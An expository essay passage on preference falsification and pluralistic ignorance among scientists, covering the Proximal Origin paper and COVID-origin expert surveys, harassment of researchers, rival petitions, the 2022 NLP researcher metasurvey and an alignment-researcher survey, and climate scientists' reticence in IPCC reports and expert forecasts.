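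Other evidence suggests that the paper overstated the authors' confidence. Public's *Top Scientists Misled Congress About Covid Origins* reports that Andersen still thought a leak possible in April 2020, so if he had stopped worrying, it was only briefly. The authors mostly attributed their change of mind to news of a pangolin coronavirus said to be up to 99% similar to SARS-CoV-2. But U.S. Right to Know's *Visual timeline* points out that within minutes of receiving the sequence they saw that the similarity was only about 90%, far too low for a direct ancestor. The lower figure does limited damage to their explanation, because the paper's argument relied on the part of the spike protein that binds to human cells, which was very similar in some pangolin viruses. That showed that nature could produce this feature, whether or not pangolins had passed the virus on. It didn't explain the furin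 site, which the pangolin viruses lacked.

In a forum thread, *The authors of the Proximal Origin paper didn't speak their mind*, one participant suggests sympathetically that the authors were learning as they went, and didn't want to feed conspiracy theories or look like crackpots if someone soon found a natural virus with a furin site. But fear of looking like a crackpot is a reputational motive, and if it made the published wording firmer than the authors' beliefs, they were falsifying their views in Kuran's sense.

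The clearest motives in the messages are Rambaut's worry about a row with China and Fouchier's about restrictions on research. In Kuran's formula, these concerns belong to intrinsic utility (the value of the outcome), not reputation. Scientists who overstate their confidence to prevent a diplomatic crisis have misled the public, but they haven't necessarily given in to peer pressure.

To settle the matter, a historian would need the authors' private estimates, made between 16 February and 17 March 2020, for the same scenarios the paper dismissed. Dated drafts would help too, especially if they showed who had strengthened each sentence and what data had arrived that week. If the wording grew firmer while the private estimates stayed the same, the authors overstated their case, but if both shifted together after new sequences came in, they changed their minds. Slack messages are not an entirely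 private record of opinion either, since each author knew the others would read them.

The evidence of self-censorship after publication is stronger. By June 2020 Andersen, the lead author, had lost some confidence in the paper's best-known claim, and he told his co-authors but not its readers. In 2023 he testified that later evidence had only strengthened the conclusion. He may well have believed that by then, and The Nation's *Amid Partisan Politicking, Revelations on a Covid Origins Article* reports that Garry told the same hearing that the wildlife trade was the most likely source. But Andersen did not tell Congress or the public in that testimony that he had earlier put the odds of a laboratory origin at 30%.

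### The 2021 letter in *Science*

In early 2021 a team convened by the World Health Organization visited Wuhan and concluded that a laboratory leak was too unlikely to need further investigation. The organisation's director-general soon said that all hypotheses remained open. On 14 May, 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* arguing that an accidental release and a natural spillover both remained viable, and calling for a proper investigation.

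Baric signed this letter, 15 months after keeping his name off the *Lancet* statement. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey also signed. He later led research that traced the early cases to a Wuhan market selling live animals, and he became a prominent advocate of a natural origin. Signing the letter didn't commit either of them to the laboratory-leak theory, though many newspaper readers took it as a sign that scientists were coming round to that theory. As usual, the organisers didn't publish a list of people who had declined.

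The *Lancet* statement had 27 signatories and the *Science* letter 18. A scientist who thought a natural origin 80% likely could have signed either, depending on whether they worried more about accusations against Chinese colleagues or a premature end to the inquiry. A reader comparing the lists might therefore have mistaken them for evidence that virologists had moved from near-unanimity to an even split in little more than a year.

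### An anonymous survey of 168 experts

John Halstead, an independent researcher, told the journal *Science* that people kept making claims about what most experts thought with "no hard data to back it up", according to Medical Brief. He approached the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, which helped produce a survey, *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024). The researchers invited 1,138 experts and got usable answers from 168 (15%) in 47 countries. The respondents were 78 epidemiologists, 74 virologists, and a smaller number of biosafety specialists and evolutionary geneticists. The researchers based the size of each region's sample on the region's estimated scientific output in epidemiology and virology.

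The researchers took unusual care to protect respondents. Experts registered for payment through a separate process, and the survey platform prevented even the team running the survey from linking answers to individuals. The questions did not ask about the actions of any country or institution. The researchers also excluded countries that Freedom House, which rates political liberty, classes as "not free". This reduced the risk of retaliation but left out China, where scientists may have the most information to share and the most reason to fear sharing it.

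On average, the experts put the probability of a natural origin at 77% and of a research-related accident at 21%. The median for a natural origin was 90%. The individual answers were widely spread:

| Probability of a natural origin | Number of experts |
| --- | --- |
| 96–100% | 42 |
| 86–95% | 46 |
| 51–85% | 48 |
| About 50% | 9 |
| 45% or less | 23 |

Most of these experts agreed with the *Lancet* signatories about the most likely origin, but not with the suggestion that only conspiracy theorists thought otherwise. Three-quarters gave at least a 5% chance to something other than a natural origin, so relatively few would have gone as far as the best-known sentence in "Proximal Origin". They were closer to the *Science* letter on the need for further inquiry, as 51% saw major gaps in what was known and only 12% wanted no more research. In June 2020, Andersen and Holmes told each other they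 put the odds of a natural origin between 70% and 90%, which would have been unremarkable among these answers.

The survey doesn't measure what experts privately thought in 2020, because it was conducted after four more years of evidence and argument. The low response rate is another weakness. The 136 experts who favoured a natural origin were 12% of those invited, and the 970 or so who gave no usable answer may have had different views. Virologists gave a natural origin a somewhat higher average probability (82%) than epidemiologists did (72%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that virologists were protecting their field.

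In *Specialist Opinion*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of risky virus research, sees in the results "a silent minority ready to speak out if anonymity is guaranteed". He may be right, but the survey doesn't show it, because nobody asked the doubters whether they had already spoken publicly, and no comparison group answered under their own names. He makes a better point about the quality of the answers. The researchers included an invented paper in a list of studies on the origin of COVID-19, and 33% of respondents claimed to be familiar with it. Anonymity can protect respondents from retaliation, but they may still answer carelessly or try to seem well read.

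Halstead also commissioned Good Judgment's *Superforecasting COVID Origins* (2024), which reached a similar result. Forecasters with excellent records of accuracy debated the question from December 2023 to February 2024 and settled on 74% for a natural origin and 25% for a research-related accident. Few of them had a career in virology to protect, so their agreement with the experts is some evidence that self-interest did not greatly distort the experts' answers. It isn't fully independent evidence, because the forecasters had to rely on virologists' papers.

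### Threats against scientists who spoke

Scientists had reasons to stay out of the argument. In October 2021, Bianca Nogrady reported in *Nature* on a survey of 321 scientists, most of whom had spoken to the media about COVID-19. More than two-thirds had bad experiences as a result. About 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15% had received death threats. In March 2022, Cathleen O'Grady reported in *Science* on a survey of researchers who had published on COVID-19, whether or not they had appeared in the media. Of the 510 who answered, 38% had faced attacks, ranging from insults to death threats.

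The lower rate in the *Science* survey makes sense, because many respondents had never been on television. Both figures could be too high for the full group of researchers each journal contacted, since someone who has received a death threat has more reason to answer a questionnaire about harassment. Only about one in 20 of the researchers *Science* contacted replied.

In the *Nature* survey, the scientists who reported the most frequent attacks were also the most likely to say that the experience had greatly affected their willingness to talk to the media. This is evidence of a chilling effect, but it is self-reported, and the survey did not measure whether they gave fewer interviews afterwards. It also left out anyone who had stayed silent from the start because of what had happened to colleagues. Much of the abuse concerned vaccines and treatments, so the rates are weak evidence about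 the origin debate in particular.

Scientists on both sides of that debate came under pressure. Petrovsky felt that the *Lancet* signatories had branded him a conspiracy theorist, while virologists who favoured a natural origin faced accusations of a cover-up. In *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024), 41 researchers argued that the resulting hostility was endangering science. According to an extract on Slashdot's *41 Science Professionals Decry Harms and Mistrust Caused By COVID Lab Leak* (2024), some scientists had moved to "less controversial and less timely topics". If so, counting only the scientists who spoke publicly would miss some who favoured a natural origin as well as some who doubted it.

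### Rival lists in 2020 and 2014

Scientists also gathered signatures for rival statements on how to respond to the pandemic. In October 2020 the academics Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff published the Great Barrington Declaration. It proposed protecting the people most vulnerable to COVID-19 while letting everyone else live normally and build up immunity through infection. Later that month opponents published the John Snow Memorandum in *The Lancet*, calling this approach a dangerous fallacy.

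The declaration eventually claimed more than 900,000 signatures and the memorandum nearly 7,000, but most of the declaration's signatories were members of the public. Its online form let people describe themselves as scientists or doctors, and journalists soon found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among them. When John Ioannidis compared the original signatories in 2022, he found highly cited scientists on both lists. Neither side had asked a random sample of epidemiologists, so neither the totals nor the eminence of the signatories shows what most epidemiologists thought.

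Virologists had had a similar dispute in July 2014, after accidents at US government laboratories. The Cambridge Working Group called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leading member, later signed the 2021 letter in *Science*. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and that existing rules were adequate. That October the US government paused funding for some of the disputed experiments. Each group gathered well over 100 signatures, and both included many eminent scientists. But the statements were about different questions. A virologist could think that most work on dangerous pathogens was safe and still want a few experiments stopped, and counting the signatures on both lists would not have shown how many virologists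 held that view.

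## Pluralistic ignorance: misjudging what colleagues think

In 2014, a virologist choosing between the Cambridge Working Group and Scientists for Science could read both lists of signatories, but she could learn little more about her colleagues' opinions from them than a journalist could. Scientists have to guess what others in their field think, and sometimes most of them guess wrong.

The social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the idea of pluralistic ignorance a century ago, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). EBSCO's *Pluralistic ignorance* traces it to his 1931 research with Daniel Katz. In *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues strictly define it as a situation in which most people in a group believe that a view is prevalent there, but most members do not hold it.

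Some of the best-known research on pluralistic ignorance is about student drinking. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller had undergraduates rate how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. The students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, which cannot be true of students in general. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes this study and cites an older survey in which almost two-thirds of students thought it was fine to get drunk occasionally as long as it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements as their own view, yet over 60% picked one of those two as the general attitude on campus.

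A student who drinks at a party despite her misgivings can see the others drinking but can't see their misgivings, so she assumes they are comfortable with it. Scientists could misread silence in the same way. Someone who keeps a worry to himself at a conference may think the other 200 people in the room are quiet because they aren't worried.

A mistaken belief about what peers think can become partly true. Prentice and Miller found that male students' private attitudes moved over time towards the position they had wrongly attributed to the average student.

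Researchers often use the term more loosely, for any large gap between what a group thinks and what its members guess it thinks. If 88% of a field holds a view and its members guess 65%, they underestimate the agreement but still know that most of the field holds the view. The Americans who underestimated public support for climate policies made a worse mistake by taking a majority for a minority. That mistake is more likely to make a scientist feel alone.

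### Falsification without ignorance, and ignorance without falsification

Preference falsification means misstating one's own views, while pluralistic ignorance means misjudging the views of others. Either can occur without the other. Suppose that every academician who signed the letter against Sakharov privately admired him and knew that the other signatories did too. Fear of the government would have been enough to make them sign, and they would all have been falsifying their preferences without being mistaken about one another.

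Suppose everyone in a chemistry department doubts the value of its weekly seminar. Nobody has ever asked about it, and each member assumes from the good attendance that the others enjoy it. They are all wrong about their colleagues, though nobody has lied or come under pressure.

Pluralistic ignorance and misstating one's own view often occur together, because colleagues who believe the misstatement will misjudge how many people hold the view. They may then expect a worse reaction to an honest answer than they would get. But publishing an anonymous poll would help only people who had misjudged their colleagues, so it would not help Sakharov's secret admirers.

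The false consensus effect seems like the opposite of pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) defines it as overestimating how common one's own view is. The climate experts with extreme forecasts who thought they were close to the average may have made this mistake.

A field can show both effects at once. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers support a statement. On average, the supporters guess that 50% of the field supports it, and the opponents guess 30%. The opponents believe 70% of the field is on their side when only 30% is, which is false consensus. The average guess across all 100 researchers is 44%, so the field underestimates support by 26 points, which is pluralistic ignorance.

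### Measuring the gap

Researchers measure pluralistic ignorance by comparing people's own views with their second-order beliefs, meaning their beliefs about what others think. They subtract the actual share of people who hold a view from the average estimate of that share. A negative result means that the view is more common than people think.

A question about people's own views is easy to confuse with one about their colleagues' views. The organisers of LEAP, a panel survey about future AI progress, asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030. Their report then presented the answers as the experts' own odds of rapid progress, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert who expects slow progress could still predict that most of the panel would choose "rapid".

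The "actual" share also depends on who answers and how. Sevincer and colleagues asked 6,074 German politicians what proportion of Germans would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and 1,599 replied. Their average guess was 29 points below the share in an online sample of the public and 56 points below the share in a sample interviewed by telephone. Since the same guesses were compared with both samples, the samples differed by about 27 points. People may sound more generous to an interviewer, and the two surveys took place at different times.

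A third difficulty is that people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess somewhere near the middle. A simple way to write this is

average guess = 50 + k × (actual share − 50)

where k is 1 if people guess correctly and 0 if everyone says 50%. If k is 0.5, a group will guess 70% for a view that 90% of its members hold, and 30% for a view that 10% hold. A researcher would find an underestimated majority and an overestimated minority, even if nobody had ever picked up a false impression from colleagues. Kevin Tiede, who led a 2026 study of climate attitudes, says in the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* that some of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance "could be due to very general thought processes when estimating proportions".

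This drift can pull a guess towards 50% but can't push it past 50% or further away from 50%, so a shift in either of those ways suggests another cause.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

The best direct measurement of pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers is the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language and produced the systems behind today's chatbots. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the results. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues based the design on a survey of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that a field's received wisdom might rest on "what most people think most people think".

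Respondents saw 32 contentious statements and chose between agreeing, weakly agreeing, weakly disagreeing and disagreeing. There was no neutral option, though they could say that a question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to answer. They then predicted what percentage of researchers in the target group would agree at least weakly, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%. The average prediction is based on the midpoint of each range.

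These are some of the results from the published version:

| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and model accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
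| Recent work is a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 57% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| A top-five system in 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
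| The field should make more use of insights from other sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |

The largest gap was on scaling, the idea that more data and computing power would be enough. This idea had prominent advocates, and respondents thought nearly half the field agreed with them, but only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the latest large models did not reflect what most researchers thought.

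Respondents also underestimated, by 19 points, the share of their colleagues who thought most work in the field was dubious. Critics may have kept quiet, or people may have heard them and thought they were unrepresentative. A doctoral student with such doubts in 2022 could easily have overestimated how unusual her view was.

A tendency to guess close to 50% could explain much of this. Agreement was 17% on the scaling-up statement and 67% on the one about dubious research, and the average guess for each was close to 50%. But this tendency can't explain why respondents predicted 42% agreement on linguistics and cognitive science when 61% agreed, because it would not have pulled the guess well below 50%. Nor were guesses pulled towards 50% on the catastrophe statement, where 36% agreed and the average guess was 37%. So respondents seem to have had some real knowledge of what their colleagues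 thought, as well as some real misconceptions.

The results on AGI and catastrophe weaken the case that pluralistic ignorance explains silence about AI risk. In 2022, a minority of language researchers thought a catastrophe plausible, and on average the field estimated the size of that minority accurately. However, "plausible" was vague. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than nuclear war, while others thought it ridiculous that anyone would give an AI the "big red button".

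The average prediction can also be accurate when many individual predictions are not. On average, respondents predicted that 35% would agree that governments should regulate NLP systems, and 41% did. But 31% of respondents predicted that fewer than 20% would agree. A supporter of regulation in that group would have felt much more alone in her view than she was. Confidence did not predict accuracy. Respondents who called themselves completely confident were off by an average of 21 points, a little more than those who called themselves slightly confident.

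The survey targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met this criterion, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Residents of Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents, compared with 26% of members. Three-quarters of respondents followed or posted about NLP on Twitter.

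These biases affect the gaps between predicted and actual views as well as the percentages, because respondents were predicting the views of all 6,323 researchers, while the "actual" figures came only from the 327 who answered. Only 22% of respondents worked in industry, where enthusiasm for scaling was probably greater. If enthusiasts were less likely to take the survey, respondents guessed the share of enthusiasts in the field more accurately than the results suggest.

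### Later surveys of AI researchers

The survey took place six months before ChatGPT was released, so its results are now historical. Nobody seems to have repeated it. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) still cited the 2022 survey for researchers' beliefs when it reviewed earlier surveys of the field.

The closest successor, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), covered a different group. In spring 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Respondents rated statements beginning "I think" and then the same statements beginning "I think the community believes". They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. But most did not expect AGI within five years, and wrongly predicted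 that the community did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety research and developing more capable AI as incompatible, when most respondents disagreed.

In this group, the researchers who might have felt out of step were those who thought AGI was further away. An alignment researcher who doubted short timelines could have kept quiet, believing that nearly everyone else was more alarmed. The evidence is weak because AE Studio recruited almost all of its respondents through a post on the forum LessWrong, and they may have taken "the community" to mean a wider group than the people who filled in the form.

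*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) found smaller errors on a less sensitive question. Experts forecast what proportion of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one existed, and guessed their own group's median answer. The AI research and policy experts guessed 53.9%, and the median was 57.5%. The other three groups' guesses were 4 to 8 points too low, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The guesses may have been close because few people would have had a reason to hide their opinion on this question.

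### Psychology professors and the penalties they fear

People can also misjudge how their colleagues would react to a view. Clark and colleagues surveyed psychology professors about ten taboo claims. For each claim, some professors were completely certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false, so there was no hidden consensus about the claims themselves.

Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones and were just as afraid of consequences, including dismissal, even though their jobs are much more secure. Yet most of the professors opposed suppressing research or punishing colleagues on moral grounds. Most also felt contempt for colleagues who petition to have papers retracted for moral reasons.

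Some of these professors may have been afraid of people who would have defended them. Others could have known that most of their colleagues were tolerant and still had good reason to worry, because a few hostile people can do a lot of damage. If 5% of the 500 people in a subfield would sign a complaint, the dean would receive one with 25 signatures. The tolerant majority could help only by speaking up, which they were also afraid to do.

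Younger, more left-leaning and female professors were generally more opposed to controversial research, so someone in a young department might correctly expect a worse reception than the overall figures suggest. The response rate was also low, and a survey about taboos may have attracted people who dislike censorship, in which case the field as a whole is less tolerant than it appears. The mismatch between fears and stated attitudes suggests pluralistic ignorance, but it counts as that only if it comes from professors overestimating how many of their colleagues favour punishment.

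### Whether correcting the mistake makes people act

If scientists keep quiet because they think they are outnumbered, telling them how many colleagues agree with them should help. Schroeder and Prentice tested a similar approach with 452 first-year students at Princeton University, who attended a one-hour discussion about alcohol in their second week on campus. Some groups, chosen at random, saw evidence that students overestimate each other's comfort with drinking and talked about it. The others discussed how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the students who had learned about the misperception reported drinking significantly less than the others.

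This result is encouraging, but it relies on self-reported drinking from the subsample of students who completed the follow-up. Students who had learned that their peers had misgivings about alcohol may also have felt freer to report drinking little.

Two recent projects on climate change were less encouraging. Sandra Geiger and colleagues surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries for *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025). In every country, people underestimated how many others believed in human-caused climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*. Showing participants the true figures did little to make them more willing to live greener lives, support climate policies or voice their opinions.

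Tiede and two colleagues also measured behaviour. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* describes their five preregistered experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the US. In the first, they asked participants whether they would donate 1% of their household income to WWF, an environmental charity, and then gave them the chance to do it. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports that 37% said they would and 4% did. Participants guessed the first figure nearly correctly, at 34%, but thought 23% would donate, almost six times the actual share.

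The second experiment offered a choice closer to signing an open letter. Participants read a Greenpeace-led constitutional complaint demanding stricter climate policies from the German government. They could join it as claimants or donate to the cause, and they again overestimated how many others would act. If scientists are similar, they may underestimate how many colleagues agree with a letter and overestimate how many would sign it. They would then take a short list of signatories as stronger evidence of disagreement than it is.

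In the last two experiments, the researchers told one group that 68% of people were willing to contribute, told another that 4% had donated, and told a third nothing. People who heard the 68% figure said they were more willing to donate. Those who heard the 4% figure were no more willing than the third group to donate, sign petitions or discuss climate change. Neither figure had a clear effect on actual donations, but a modest effect would be easy to miss because a group of 500 would contain only about 20 donors. Tiede notes that more people might have donated with more time and a choice of charity.

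Correcting misperceptions has worked better elsewhere. *Misperceived Norms About Diversity and Inclusion* reports that telling Americans how many others supported diversity made them more supportive and led to more inclusive behaviour. The difference may be partly due to what people stand to lose by acting. A donation of 1% of income costs the same however many people approve, while a student who drinks less at a party has little to lose except her friends' good opinion. Signing a letter is more like drinking less at a party, because the main risk is social and usually falls as more colleagues sign. It is therefore plausible that correcting scientists' beliefs about their colleagues would affect signatures more than correction affected donations.

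How people learn what others really think may matter too, because private messages don't create common knowledge. The Princeton students discussed the evidence in a room with people they lived alongside, while the participants in the climate experiments each read a percentage on a screen. Researchers could test this by sending the results of an anonymous poll privately to members of some departments, presenting them at a meeting in others, and then inviting everyone to sign the same letter.

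## Climate scientists: caution in print and doubts about advocacy

Some climate scientists have long argued that their colleagues are more worried than their papers suggest. Some opponents of climate policy have claimed instead that many scientists privately doubt that humans are warming the planet. Researchers have surveyed climate scientists often enough to test both claims.

Much of the argument is about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose volunteer authors assess published climate research every few years. Governments rely on its reports, so restraint in them has more effect than in an interview.

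### Hansen and the missing glaciologist

The NASA climate scientist James Hansen was a witness in a lawsuit that carmakers brought against California's air regulator. He had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed, and he couldn't think of one on the spot. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, writes that this dismayed him because he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with the relevant scientists.

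The climate scientist James Hansen thought that "scientific reticence", his term for scientists' reluctance to warn of the dangers of climate change, came partly from the caution that science rightly rewards and partly from worries about funding. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that people seemed to find Mercer's critics more authoritative, and he believed that scientists who played down the dangers did better at winning grants. After Hansen published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper.

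Hansen's best evidence comes from a conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in the late 1980s. He had recently told Congress that human-caused warming was under way, and other scientists at the conference complained about his testimony to the journalist Richard Kerr. They said that most of those present would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there, though no ballot was held. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". That is a direct admission of self-censorship, but it came from only some of the participants.

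Hansen's evidence about ice sheets is weaker. A glaciologist could be deeply concerned and still expect sea level to rise by 40 centimetres. Hansen concluded that much of the field was close to his own position, but the later survey of IPCC authors found that people with extreme forecasts often think they are near the average. He admitted he could not see how to prove that reticence existed.

### Erring on the side of least drama

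In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) collected earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened. If scientists shy away from alarming conclusions, their predictions should turn out too mild more often than too severe. In 2001, for example, the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had simulated. The temperature projections were mostly about right, but those in the panel's first report were too high.

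Brysse and colleagues call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint and dispassion so much that they demand stronger evidence for dramatic claims than for less dramatic ones. They point out that geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs, even though no industry was pressing them to. Outside criticism also makes scientists more cautious. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unusually warm, no hole appeared, and the *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

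A prediction that turns out too mild is poor evidence that scientists hid their opinions. A model that leaves out fast-flowing ice will give a low figure even if everyone who uses it says what they think. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18–59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out future acceleration of the ice sheets because its authors didn't think they could estimate it. Richard Alley, a lead author, said that many people had urged them to extrapolate but "we dug our heels in". The report disclosed the omission. Someone who saw only the range would have been misled, but that doesn't mean the authors were concealing a higher number they believed.

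The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) similarly objects that such cases show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. It also points out that the theory is convenient because it lets people discount any scientist who disputes an exciting doomsday scenario.

Brysse and colleagues' interviews come closer to showing a gap between private and published views. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many IPCC scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He attributed this partly to the treatment of Ben Santer, a lead author whom industry "absolutely vilified" after the 1995 report linked warming to human activity. If Shanklin was right, some authors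 falsified their views to protect their reputations or the panel's. But he was describing what other people believed, and the researchers had no private estimates to compare with the published ones.

The IPCC has since raised its sea-level projections. In 2021 it put the likely rise by 2100 at up to about one metre if emissions were very high, and it could not rule out nearly two metres. The 2007 range therefore left out a serious risk, but the newer figures are still far below the five metres in an example Hansen gave that year.

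### Seepage

*Seepage* (2015), by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues, argues that contrarian claims can influence even the scientists who rebut them. Scientists whom critics call alarmists may tone down their conclusions to avoid fitting the stereotype. They may hear so much public doubt that they overestimate how common it is, which is a form of pluralistic ignorance. They may also assume that propaganda affects only other people, and so fail to guard against it.

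The main example is the "hiatus", an apparent slowdown in surface warming after 1998. Contrarians said global warming had stopped. Many scientists who knew it hadn't still adopted the word and wrote papers to explain the slowdown. In *How climate science denial affects the scientific community*, a University of Bristol statement, one of the paper's authors said that scientists had sometimes let contrarian claims "frame the language of their scientific thinking" and had overstated uncertainty as a result.

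The psychological mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them comes largely from other groups. Climate scientists also had an ordinary reason to study the slowdown, which was to find out where the heat was going. Richard Betts of the UK Met Office wrote a long critique of the paper. Lewandowsky replied in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"* (Shaping Tomorrow's World). He also quoted Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, who said the results "strike a chord with me".

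Seepage would be harder to detect than reticence. Reticent scientists could state their actual views in an anonymous survey, but scientists who have absorbed a contrarian framing would give the same cautious answer in private as in public. The surveys below therefore can't rule seepage out.

### How much warming IPCC authors expect

Three surveys have asked IPCC authors how much warming they expect by 2100. *Nature* ran the first, and *Scientific American* reprinted its report as *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021). Seth Wynes and colleagues ran the second for *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*. *The Guardian* published the third in May 2024, and the figures cited here for that survey come from Common Dreams.

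| Survey | Scientists contacted | Replies | Expected warming by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Nature*, 2021 | 233 authors of the physical science report | 92 (about 40%) | 60% expected at least 3 °C |
| Wynes and colleagues, 2022 | 909 authors of reports since 2018 | 211 (23%) | Median 2.7 °C; 86% expected more than 2 °C |
| *The Guardian*, 2024 | 843 senior authors of reports since 2018 | 383 (45%) | 77% expected at least 2.5 °C; nearly half expected at least 3 °C |

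The IPCC's reports describe how much warming would follow from various emissions paths but not how likely each path is. Its 2021 report warned that without immediate and large-scale emissions cuts, limiting warming to 1.5 °C or even 2 °C "will be beyond reach". IPCC scientists presenting the report stressed that the world could still meet these goals. A few weeks later, most of the IPCC authors who answered *Nature* said they expected at least 3 °C of warming.

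These positions are compatible, since a goal can be achievable even if governments will probably miss it. But someone who heard only the official message might have been more hopeful than the people who wrote it.

The authors' forecasts were not secret, and they were not especially alarming compared with published ones. The median in Wynes's survey, 2.7 °C, matched a public projection of where existing national policies would lead. The forecast that the IPCC left out was about politics, which is outside most climate scientists' expertise. Nearly three-quarters of *Nature*'s respondents thought the panel should refrain from advocacy, and two scientists wrote to the journal objecting that the poll was about opinions, not science. *Nature* kept the answers anonymous, but some respondents chose to share their names, according to YouGov.

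Wynes and colleagues also asked authors to guess the average answer, and offered the five most accurate the chance to direct $100 to a charity. The median guess matched the median of the authors' own forecasts for both temperature (2.7 °C) and the chance of reaching 3 °C (50%). On two other questions, the authors thought their peers were slightly more optimistic than they were themselves. They expected net zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2075 but thought their peers would say 2070, and they expected the world to be removing 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050 but thought their peers would say 6 billion.

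Wynes and colleagues suggest that this difference could be weak evidence that climate scientists avoid sharing alarming predictions. The evidence is very weak, because the difference disappears on the two questions about temperature, where reticence should matter most. An IPCC author who expects 3 °C of warming has little reason to feel alone in that view.

Most of the scientists contacted didn't answer these surveys. Wynes and colleagues reweighted their results by gender, continent and area of expertise, and the averages hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for the possibility that pessimists were more willing to reply.

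### Why many don't campaign

Two-thirds of *Nature*'s respondents said they engaged in climate advocacy. Nearly all of these advocates used speeches, publications or videos, and 43% had signed letters or petitions. These signers made up about 28% of all respondents, while 88% of respondents called global warming a crisis. So at least six in ten saw a crisis but did not report signing anything about it. *Nature* didn't ask whether anyone had invited them to sign or whether they agreed with the text, so the survey can't show how many refused.

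Fabian Dablander and colleagues surveyed 9,220 scientists from all disciplines in 115 countries for *Climate change engagement of scientists* (2024). About 29% had taken part in climate advocacy, 23% in legal protests and 10% in civil disobedience. The true shares are probably lower, since only a few per cent of the scientists invited took the survey, and those who cared about climate change had more reason to do so. The researchers concluded that scientists face two sets of barriers. Scientists may be unwilling to act because they doubt that it would work or that it is their job. Those who are willing may still lack time or fear for their credibility.

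*The role of gender in peer-group perceptions of climate scientists' media statements* reports in its introduction that many scientists who are convinced that advocacy is important still refrain from it. Some lack training in communication, while others expect to lose credibility, which women have particular reason to worry about. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear that the public will stop trusting science from the fear that colleagues will stop trusting the scientist's research.

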